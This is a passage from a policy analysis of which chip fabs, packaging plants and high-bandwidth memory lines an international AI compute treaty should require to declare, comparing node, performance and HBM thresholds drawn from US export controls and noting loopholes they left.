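|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 12 nm (Nvidia V100) | Yes | No | No | No |
| TSMC 7 nm (Nvidia A100) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SMIC 7 nm class (Huawei Ascend 910B) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
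| TSMC 4N (Nvidia H100) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A 7 nm threshold keeps SMIC's most important lines on the register but removes companies that stopped earlier, such as GlobalFoundries, whose best process is 12 nm. No one would choose a 12 nm accelerator today, but these chips still matter under an agreement with compute limits as low as those in the MIRI draft. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, which are 12 nm chips, using about 3 × 10²³ operations, well inside the monitored range.

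The more serious drawback of a narrower threshold is the loss of warning. The closest real test is an export rule. From late 2020 the United States barred unlicensed sales to SMIC of equipment for making chips at 10 nm and below, but did not restrict its established 14 nm business. The South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC achieves 7-nm tech breakthrough* cites TechInsights' finding that SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung. SMIC would have had nothing to declare during those two years under a 7 nm threshold, whereas a 16/14 nm threshold would have put it on the register from the start and given inspectors a baseline for comparison. SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* pointed out at the time that US officials had also granted export licences, so the threshold was not the export rule's only weakness.

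A 7 nm threshold is also harder to define. Fabs use FinFETs at both 14 nm and 7 nm, so drafters couldn't distinguish the two by transistor shape and would need a measurement. The obvious one, the distance between the finest metal lines (minimum metal pitch), can badly mislead. Tom's Hardware gives a pitch of 32.5 nm for SMIC's N+3 and about 36 nm for Panther Lake, an Intel processor made on the much newer 18A process. By that measure SMIC is ahead of Intel, yet 18A packs transistors more densely, is far more efficient and uses gate-all-around transistors. A treaty would probably have to combine several dimensions, and each would be open to dispute.

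Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, so a 5 nm threshold would cover most current production with a very short list of plants. It would miss the factories that made the A100 and those that make the Ascend 910B. It would also lead to a dispute over SMIC's N+3, the process other states would most want declared. Patel and colleagues put N+3 at roughly 6 nm, and Tom's Hardware calls it a third-generation 7 nm node, so SMIC could use either description to stay off the register.

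An EUV threshold would cover any plant that has an EUV scanner. This is far easier to check than a plant's node, since the scanners are enormous and ASML knows where it installed every one. But the threshold would miss plants that make advanced chips without EUV, as SMIC already does. TSMC and Intel also developed 7 nm-class processes without it, according to SemiAnalysis, although that doesn't settle how many good chips a fab can get by multipatterning. The threshold would also bring in some DRAM fabs, because memory makers have begun to use EUV scanners. And it depends on EUV remaining the main way to make fine features. One possible alternative is nanoimprint, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on nanoimprint machines that it judged capable of producing advanced-node chips.

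EUV use makes more sense as a supplement to the main threshold of 16/14 nm. A treaty could also require any plant with an EUV scanner to declare, whatever it claims to make. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs. They think a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, but might become feasible if the computing power needed to break an agreement fell far enough.

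### Where a plant ends

A threshold for plants also needs a rule for what counts as one plant. The US bureau normally counts each building as a separate facility, but in December 2024 it added a warning sign for fabs physically connected to a building that produces advanced-node chips. If a bridge, tunnel or other link joins the two, an equipment supplier has to treat both as a single advanced facility. The supplier can treat them separately only if the bureau, rather than the customer, confirms in an advisory opinion that the second building's node is not advanced.

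This addresses SMIC's two fabs joined by an overhead wafer track, but does less about buildings that are only near each other. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride start-up that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic maker under US sanctions. Pengjin could import nearly all the Western equipment that PXW could not. A company could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Patel and colleagues conclude that export controls should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

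A treaty could require declarations by production line, by building or by site. A line is the most precise unit, but different products share the same scanners and etchers, and managers can reassign a machine to another line without moving it. A building is easy to check because an inspector can walk around it and a satellite can photograph it, but a bridge can link production in separate buildings. A site includes everything within a common perimeter, which leaves the least room for concealment but also brings in older fabs on large campuses.

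The Chemical Weapons Convention uses all three levels, distinguishing a plant site, the plants on it and the production units inside each plant. A chip treaty could similarly require the state to declare the site, list every building on it, and give the finest node and the installed wafer starts for each building. Inspectors could then concentrate on the advanced buildings and anything connected to them. The convention defines a plant site partly by common operational control, but Pengjin and PXW are separate companies on paper, so a chip treaty's definition should consider distance as well as ownership. A site rule would still not stop a company from moving machines between distant sites, so inspectors would also need a list of the machines.

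### Ordinary products

The main objection to a 16/14 nm threshold is that it mostly covers ordinary products. The owner of a fab that makes phone processors or car parts would reasonably ask why it has to report to an AI treaty body.

Setting the threshold at a finer node would reduce the number of plants covered, but ordinary chips dominate even at 3–5 nm because phone companies are among the first customers for each new process. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains that, for flash memory, the bureau could set a limit of 128 layers to separate sensitive chips from those easily bought on the open market. No logic node separates AI chips from other chips in a similar way.

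A better reply is that a declaration is far less burdensome than an inspection. The state would supply only each plant's location, node and installed wafer starts. The inspections in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* involve cameras and interviews with employees. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes inspectors checking that a fab makes only authorised chip designs, which would require access to its customers' secrets. A fab that makes phone chips could reasonably object to such inspections and still provide the information for a declaration.

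Export controls are a poor guide to the burden of a wide declaration threshold, because an export rule can block a sale and a declaration would not. Companies told the bureau in 2023 that they often could not tell whether a Chinese fab was covered, and that they would abandon deals or apply for licences they might not need. Under a treaty, the state that hosts the fab would determine once whether it was covered.

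The bureau has combined a wide node rule with exemptions. Since January 2025, it has presumed that a logic chip exported by a foundry or packaging company is a controlled data-centre chip if it is at 16/14 nm or below or has non-planar transistors. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on approved designers, approved packaging companies and criteria for other trusted designers. The bureau added them because it expected the wide rule to cover many low-risk transactions. A treaty could similarly require plants to declare based on their node, then excuse some from anything further based on evidence about their products.

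The case for this threshold depends on keeping declaration separate from inspection, which the MIRI draft does not do. Its Article VI applies monitoring to every plant it covers, and a plant leaves the system only after supervised decommissioning or repurposing. If drafters simply added a 16/14 nm threshold to that article's annex, phone-chip fabs would face full monitoring, and the argument that declaration is a small burden would fail. The annex would need a lighter tier in which a plant declares its capacity and has no further obligations until it starts making AI chips or its figures become inconsistent.

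China would have another reason to resist. In 2023 exporters asked the US government to name the Chinese fabs that make advanced-node chips, and in December 2024 the government responded by adding more companies to its sanctions list. A treaty register based on the same definition would give Washington a complete, officially confirmed list of these fabs. China would be unlikely to accept the wide threshold unless the treaty also restricted the use of declarations for export controls.

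## The case for declaring by chip performance

China would have less reason to object if the treaty required declarations only from fabs that make AI chips. A performance threshold would cover only plants making chips above a stated computing speed. A maker of phone processors or networking chips would have no obligations, however advanced its machines were.

An AI agreement is meant to limit computing power, and a wafer of modem chips adds none that anyone could use to train a large model. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already counts a data centre's computing capacity regardless of what its chips were designed for, and a performance threshold would extend that approach to chip factories. It would also cover some plants that a 16/14 nm threshold misses. If engineers managed to build a fast enough accelerator with flat transistors at 28 nm, the plant making it would have to declare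 its capacity.

No published treaty proposal sets a performance threshold for fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest, in its discussion of data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to exclude harmless sites by identifying certain chips as "AI chips", as US export controls do. Those controls are the obvious source of definitions and numbers.

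### Total processing performance and performance density

The US controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The 2 in the formula is there because each step counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Datasheets usually count the same way. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, has a TPP of 4,800 either way. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. The formula includes the performance of every processing unit on the chip but excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

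Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, including any switched-off parts, but excludes memory dies. A chip with only planar transistors has no applicable die area, so only the limit based on TPP alone can bring it under the controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) places a chip in its stricter tier if it meets either of these tests:

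- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes give these results for three of its chips:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | US tier |
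|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Stricter |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Stricter |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |

The A100 exceeds the main limit by only 4%. The H20 falls below the lower tier by 32 points of TPP on one test and 0.3 points of density on the other, because Nvidia designed it for sale in China under these limits.

For a treaty about factories, density is arguably the more useful measure, because it approximates computing power per wafer. A wafer with 60 dies of the H100's size yields up to 60 H100-equivalents. If the same dies had a density just under 3.2, the wafer would yield about 10. A chip as fast as the H20 needs at least 740 mm² of logic to stay below that density, so Nvidia has to use a nearly full-size die to sell 15% of an H100's computing power.

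### The A800, the H800 and the H20

Much of the history of the US limits consists of Nvidia designing chips to fit them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first limits in October 2022. They restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data transfer to and from other chips. The speed limit now corresponds to a TPP of 4,800, and ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the transfer limit as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Training a large model involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a limit on the links between them seemed a sensible way to single out AI hardware.

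Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia reduced the speed of their links to 400 GB/s. The new chips were still about as fast as the originals at AI arithmetic, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security later acknowledged that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

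A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link speed and added performance density and the lower tier. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes were meant to stop buyers from matching the performance of one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The revision also exempted chips below a TPP of 4,800 that companies neither design nor market for data centres, such as many gaming chips. That exemption would be risky in a treaty, because a state could describe its chips as gaming hardware.

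Nvidia announced the H20 within weeks of the new limits, which held the chip to a fraction of the H100's speed. The H20 kept fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. In 2025 the US government required an export licence for it anyway, then approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The first lesson for a treaty is that declaration should not depend on a chip exceeding two limits at once, because a designer can then avoid it by giving up whichever feature matters less. The 2023 limits are better because the TPP limit of 4,800 applies by itself, but the density test still covers only chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

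The H20 also suggests that the US limits are too high for an agreement as strict as the MIRI draft. About 107 H20s have the same TPP as 16 H100s, the cluster size at which monitoring begins under that draft. A register based on the US limits would omit a fab that made only H20s, even though a single server room could hold enough of them to require monitoring.

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with part of its capacity disabled after fabrication. A treaty would therefore have to rate a die by all the processing units printed on it, including any that are disabled.

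### The 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a much higher pair of thresholds. Officials previously presumed they would refuse licences to export controlled AI chips to China, but they now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

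The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X, whose memory bandwidth is about 6,000 GB/s. Officials appear to have set the new ceilings just above the AMD chip's figures.

These numbers change only how officials treat a licence application. The 4,800 limit still determines whether a chip needs a licence. The exporter must also show that shipments to China will not exceed half of the product's shipments to US customers, and that the exports will not delay US orders. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

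Within three years, the fastest Nvidia AI chip that China could hope to buy legally went from the H800 down to the H20 and back up to the H200. Trade policy explains much of that movement. A treaty could borrow the formula for TPP, but it should set its own threshold rather than refer to the US regulation, because otherwise Washington could change the treaty's scope by amending its export rules.

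### The Sophgo case

A performance threshold works only if someone knows how fast the chip is. The US formula uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. That works for Nvidia, which advertises its speeds, but a chip built for a government's own data centres may have no brochure. The foundry has the layout, but may have to rely on the customer's description of what the chip does.

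In October 2024, TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC found that the die matched one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. If the dies were as large as the H100's, every thousand wafers Huawei obtained this way would have supplied about 42,000 working dies at a 70% yield.

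TSMC had good reason to be careful, since it faced legal penalties and had plenty of other customers. It still missed the diversion, and the evidence came from a finished product. TSMC would be on any register because of its work for Nvidia, so the false description would have distorted only its output figures. At a fab with no acknowledged AI customers, a similar description could keep the whole plant off the register, and the owner might be complicit.

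### Combining small dies

An accurate datasheet for a die can still mislead, because a packaging plant can join several dies into one accelerator. Suppose a designer divides an H100-class processor into dies of 80 mm² and keeps its performance density of 19.4. Each die has a TPP of about 1,556, just below the 1,600 floor, so it passes every US test. Ten of these dies in one package have a combined TPP within 2% of an H100's.

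This would use silicon efficiently. About 775 such dies fit on a wafer by the standard approximation for round wafers, enough for 76 H100-equivalents before losses. The same wafer holds only 60 full-size dies, because large dies leave more unused space at the edge. Links between the small dies would offset some of this gain, and packaging would be harder. But the foundry could truthfully report that it had never made a chip above the limit. The finished package would far exceed the limit, because TPP adds up all the processing units in it. By then, however, the dies may be in another company's plant or another country.

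### The January 2025 presumption

The bureau's response was to reverse the burden of proof. Under the rule it issued in January 2025, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip has to work through four steps:

1. If the chip is at 16/14 nm or below, or has non-planar transistors, the company must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip in the stricter tier. Such a chip needs a licence.
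2. If the bureau has approved the chip's designer, the designer's own statement of TPP and performance density can overcome the presumption. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. "Authorised" designers based in Taiwan and certain other countries could also vouch for their chips, provided the foundry reported their AI chip orders every quarter.
3. If the designer has neither status, the presumption depends on who packages the chip. A foundry that does its own packaging outside China and other arms-embargoed countries could certify that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. So could any of 24 approved packaging companies. (For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 and later 40 billion.)
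4. If no trusted company can vouch for the chip, the exporter has to treat it as an AI chip and get a licence.

The reports on authorised designers include a vetting form meant to identify front companies like the one TSMC appears to have dealt with. Its questions include whether the customer lacks a website, has ordered more than a firm of its size would need, or is paying above the market price.

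The transistor count is deliberately crude. The company multiplies the area of each advanced die by the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimetre, then adds up the results for all the advanced dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 300 mm² of silicon. Ten dies of 80 mm² would total 80 billion transistors, so using small dies would not get around the threshold. The method tends to overcount, so a company with a borderline chip can run design software on the layout to get a better estimate.

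The bureau's earlier warning threshold of 50 billion transistors, which took effect in November 2023, only required a foundry to make further inquiries. It was also too high, because the A100 has 54 billion transistors by Nvidia's count, and a slightly smaller design of the same generation could fall below the threshold and still exceed the density limit.

Even a limit of 30 billion transistors may be too high for newer processes. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A design with 29 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,700, well above 4,800. The area method would probably overcount its transistors, so the presumption would still apply, but a count from the layout could overcome it. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit is an advanced AI chip. That seems right for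 most chips, but perhaps not for one that a state has designed to stay under the limit.

The rule is also hard to draft. Read literally, its closing paragraph applies the presumption to packages below 30 billion transistors, the opposite of what the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation describes. A month later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected a different mistake in the same entry but repeated this one.

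The presumption still applies. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirmed that the rule was in effect in mid-2026, although the government had stopped enforcing the broader AI Diffusion Rule issued the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. On 19 November 2026, a new rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The third step above describes the 2025 version, which was less strict than the current one.

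### How a treaty could word the presumption

A treaty could use the same device without the licence. The following wording adapts the US rule and does not come from any treaty proposal:

1. The technical body shall presume that a plant produces AI chips if the plant makes logic dies at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors.
2. The host state may rebut the presumption for a product by providing a certificate from a recognised examiner that the finished package contains fewer than the agreed number of transistors on such dies.
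3. The examiner shall count every such die in the package, including any part that the manufacturer has disabled.
4. The technical body shall treat dies that have left the fab as AI chips until an examiner has certified the packages that contain them.
5. If the state rebuts the presumption for all of a plant's products, the plant has no further duties until it begins a new product.

The fourth clause deals with stockpiles, since a state could otherwise store small dies indefinitely and assemble them after leaving the agreement.

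The draft leaves out an exemption for approved designers. The United States can accept Nvidia's word because it can punish Nvidia for lying. It has far less leverage over Huawei, and China would not want to depend on the honesty of American companies. If each side approved its own designers, the exemption would cover the companies that the other side worries about.

Large ordinary chips would be a problem without that exemption. Apple's M3 Max laptop processor, for example, has 92 billion transistors and would exceed any transistor limit low enough to be useful. A treaty would have to either add a second test for such chips, perhaps measuring the TPP of samples, or keep their makers on the register.

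The presumption also undermines the original promise to leave other plants alone. To rebut it, a state has to identify the plant and account for everything made there. That is more than a declaration under the 16/14 nm threshold would require, so a fab owner might well prefer to declare. Performance therefore seems a poor test of whether a plant must be registered, but a reasonable test of what a registered plant must then do, such as whether it must report its output by chip model.

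### Trusted packagers between rivals

The US rule relies on packaging companies because they know which dies go into the finished product. The bureau's list excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, because the bureau expects such companies to face pressure to give false information. China could raise the same concern about Intel and Amkor, two American companies on the list.

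Even if both sides accepted a packager in a third country, neither would want to send it their best AI dies, because the packager could copy or tamper with them and a crisis could cut off access to the finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar problem, the need for data centres that rival states would both trust to re-run each other's AI workloads, and calls this "a tall order". A shared packaging plant would probably be harder still, because it would have to handle the whole output, not just a sample.

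The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips offers a more modest model. Before any shipment leaves for China, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The laboratory can choose a representative sample to test, and it must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, which would not work for a treaty. Each side could instead name a laboratory, and both could test samples from the same batch. But a speed test would measure only the chip's performance at the time, and the owner could have throttled it beforehand.

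Counting transistors suits rival countries better because it requires little information. An inspector needs to know how many advanced dies are in the package, how large they are and which process made them. An X-ray can show the dies, and a cut through a sample can show whether the transistors have fins. The treaty could set one density figure for each process generation and use the highest figure when the generation is disputed. The inspector would never need the layout, and the dies would stay in the country that made them.

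Inspectors at each state's own packaging plants would then be the trusted party, so states would not need a neutral company. The inspectors would have to compare the number of dies leaving the fab with the number reaching packaging, and ask about any missing dies. A state could still send dies to a packaging plant it had never declared, so the register would need to include packaging plants too.

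## The case for using high-bandwidth memory as the trigger

Packaging plants join logic dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which very few factories make. A treaty could use HBM production as the trigger for declaration. Any plant that made HBM would have to declare its capacity, but a logic fab would not unless another rule covered it. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not define HBM, so the numbers for this threshold have to come from US export controls, which do define it.

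### Few makers and few other uses

Phone and AI processors can be made on the same production line, but phones rarely use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security says "almost all" advanced chips for AI data centres contain HBM. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), every major AI chip maker uses it, including Huawei, and the three main suppliers control 97% of HBM wafer production.

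AI chips need HBM because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running models, has 288 GB of HBM and reads it at 8,601 GB/s, according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese survey of inference chips. If a model filled that memory and needed every weight for each token, one user could get at most about 30 tokens a second. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit would be about three tokens a second, even if the processor were faster.

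HBM has other uses. AMD first put it in a gaming graphics card in 2015. Intel's Xeon Max server processor uses Samsung HBM2E, the memory examined in TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, and scientific supercomputers also use HBM. But these markets are small compared with AI, and an HBM register would contain far fewer irrelevant plants than a list of advanced logic fabs.

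Most of the plants would be South Korean. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). An agreement between the United States and China without South Korea would leave out most of the world's supply.

### HBM generations and memory bandwidth density

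The simplest rule would name the generations: HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, defines the main generations, and manufacturers advertise which generation they sell.

But a threshold that lists types of HBM by name is easy to avoid. Tom's Hardware reports that JEDEC has already published a variant called SPHBM4, which puts HBM4 memory in an ordinary package without the expensive interposer. A list that stopped at HBM4 might not cover it. Huawei has announced "proprietary" HBM, which need not follow any JEDEC standard. Names are also a poor guide to performance. A person familiar with tests of the HBM3E made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, told Reuters that it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

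In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security chose a physical measure instead:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

Memory above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China, whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard. The bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. Bandwidth figures that SK Hynix presented at a 2026 conference, reported in ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), give an idea of the margin:

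| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
| HBM3 | 717 | 121 | 5.9 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 141 | 14.5 |

The HBM3 row uses the footprint of the stacks on an H100. Manufacturers' speeds differ within a generation (Micron advertises more than 1,200 GB/s for HBM3E, compared with SK Hynix's 1,024), but not enough to bring any of them near the limit. Ordinary memory is well below the limit. Each GDDR7 chip on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card delivers 112 GB/s from a package of about 170 mm², a density of less than 0.7 GB/s per mm².

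A limit on bandwidth alone would have been simpler, but a designer could get around it with smaller stacks. Under a limit of 400 GB/s per stack, for example, a manufacturer could split an HBM2E stack into two stacks of 230 GB/s each, and the customer could place twice as many around the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected this to add little cost. Halving the stack halves both its bandwidth and its area, so its bandwidth density stays at 4.2 GB/s per square millimeter.

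The US wording leaves one loophole, because if a stack comes inside a package, the exporter divides its bandwidth by the area of the package. An HBM2E stack in a package of 230 mm² or more, about twice its own size, would no longer exceed the limit. A treaty should always use the area of the stack itself and calculate bandwidth from the highest speed at which a sample will run.

The US rules also set a density ceiling of 3.3 for one exemption, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. People sometimes mistake this ceiling for the main limit. A US or allied company can send HBM with a density below 3.3 to a packaging site in China without a licence if the designer of the finished chip bought the memory directly, the memory goes straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip stays below the US limits for AI chips. The Next Platform's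 *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimates the density of HBM2 at 3.1, so it qualifies, while HBM2E does not. Officials told the think tank CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through, according to its *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

A treaty should set the threshold at 2 rather than 3.3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, which use HBM2, so chips with this older memory can do training that the MIRI draft would monitor. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT was still making HBM2-class memory in early 2026. A threshold of 3.3 would have kept CXMT's first HBM line off the register while the company learned to make more advanced memory.

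### Three definitions of advanced DRAM

Memory bandwidth density applies to a finished stack, but a DRAM fab makes single dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore needed a separate test to decide which Chinese DRAM fabs should lose access to US equipment, and it has written three such tests.

The first was the October 2022 limit, a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. But memory density depends on the layout of the memory cells as well as on half-pitch. Engineers give the area of a memory cell as a multiple of F², where F is roughly the half-pitch. DRAM makers generally use a 6F² cell, which at 18 nm comes to:

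6 × 18² = 1,944 nm², or 0.00194 µm²

*China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that CXMT presented a working 4F² cell at a conference in December 2023. The US half-pitch test covered the cell because CXMT built it at 18 nm. At 20 nm, the same layout would need only 4 × 20² = 1,600 nm², less than a conventional 18 nm cell, but the test would have missed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security later cited this gap and makers' ability to raise density by stacking dies as reasons for dropping half-pitch. The test also failed to capture HBM.

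The December 2024 replacement classed DRAM as advanced if it met either of two conditions:

- a cell area below 0.0019 µm²
- a memory density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre

Under the second condition, a stack's density is the total capacity of its layers divided by its footprint. An HBM2E stack holding 16 GB (128 gigabits) on 110 mm² has a density of about 1.2 gigabits per mm², roughly four times the limit.

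The new numbers were wrong for single dies. The bureau had taken them from an industry roadmap, whose entry for 18 nm DRAM is based on a cell area of 0.00194 µm², the same as in the calculation above. Officials found from production data that DRAM sold as 18 nm was less dense, with cells of about 0.0026 µm² and dies holding about 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The rule therefore missed some of the fabs it was supposed to cover.

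Six weeks later, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20. It also corrected a note on measuring density, which used gigabytes although the limit was in gigabits, an eightfold difference. Finally, it added a third condition, which classifies any DRAM with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) per die as advanced.

The TSV condition covers HBM dies before they are stacked, because the vias are already in place. Without it, a company could make HBM dies on an old process with large cells, and neither of the other two tests would cover them until they were stacked. This is presumably why the bureau included the condition, although it says only that the TSV number ensures that the definition covers all the DRAM it intended to cover.

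For a treaty, the TSV condition is also the only one of the three that distinguishes HBM from other memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron moved past the 18 nm generation years ago, so the other two conditions cover nearly all the memory they now make for phones and laptops. ServeTheHome reports more than 20,000 TSVs for SK Hynix's HBM4, far above the limit. Some large server memory modules also use stacked DRAM, but with only hundreds of TSVs per die.

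Washington could fix its mistake in six weeks because it did not need anyone else's agreement. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto a corrected definition, and a country whose fabs the original definition had accidentally missed would have a strong reason to do so. Drafters should therefore measure real memory chips from every major manufacturer before they set the threshold.

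### The DRAM fab, the TSV line or the stacking line

SK Hynix makes HBM in roughly the following order. After the memory cells are in place, the company etches holes for the TSVs, fills them with copper and adds the metal wiring. It then thins the wafers, finishes the back, cuts out the dies and stacks them on a base die, which connects the memory to the processor. Finally, it tests each stack before sending it to the packaging plant. A treaty could attach the duty to declare at several points in this process.

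Declaring every DRAM fab would be the widest option. CXMT earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters, and nearly all of that came from conventional memory. The other makers would also have to declare plants that mostly supply computers and phones. This information would still be useful because makers can convert DRAM capacity to HBM. AI Frontiers attributes much of an estimated 50% jump in DRAM prices in late 2025 to memory makers moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. A register without DRAM fabs would show how much HBM a state makes now, but not how much more it could make by converting DRAM capacity.

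The TSV line is a more selective threshold. A treaty should define the line by the number of vias in the dies it produces, such as 3,000, rather than by its equipment. CSIS explains that US controls cover only the more advanced TSV tools because manufacturers of older chips use TSV equipment too. Counting vias requires a sample and a microscope. But SK Hynix fills the vias before it finishes the wiring, so the TSV line may be a few machines inside a large DRAM fab, and inspectors would need access to that fab to find them.

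The stacking line is the easiest place to count high-bandwidth memory stacks. Every stack goes through a final test, so the plant already has a record of how many worked, and inspectors could check that number against shipments. But a rule that covered only stacking would leave out stockpiles of unstacked dies. It could also miss a plant that another company runs, since stacking doesn't have to happen where the dies are made.

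The best arrangement is probably to cover both of the later steps. Any plant that makes DRAM dies with more than 3,000 TSVs would declare itself and report its wafers, and any plant that stacks such dies would declare itself and report its tested stacks, with their capacity and speed. Ordinary DRAM fabs would give only their location and installed wafer starts. Memory makers are turning to logic processes for the base die, and a logic foundry may supply it. Supplying base dies would not by itself require the foundry to declare, but inspectors could also compare its shipments with the number of stacks reported, since each stack needs one base die.

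Reporting stacks at the point of manufacture would also address a loophole in US export controls. In late 2024 and early 2025, Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory. They could export these products legally because the US limit on memory applies only to stacks that are not yet part of a processor package. AI Frontiers cites SemiAnalysis's judgement that this trade has since stopped. If the manufacturer had already reported the stacks, inspectors could ask which accelerators they went into.

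The US licence exception contains a simple version of this check. When HBM goes to certain packaging sites, the exporter must compare the number of stacks sent with the number that come back in finished chips. If the two differ by more than 1%, the exporter must find out why before shipping any more, and report the discrepancy within 60 days if it cannot. A 1% limit may be too generous for a treaty. A site that handled 7 million stacks a year could lose 70,000 without exceeding it, enough for almost 9,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. But packaging sometimes ruins 1% of the parts, so a tighter limit would only work if inspectors also counted the scrap.

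### Chinese HBM production

China is the only country outside the established suppliers' supply chain with a serious HBM programme, and its output is still small. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October 2026, Reuters added that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its output met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

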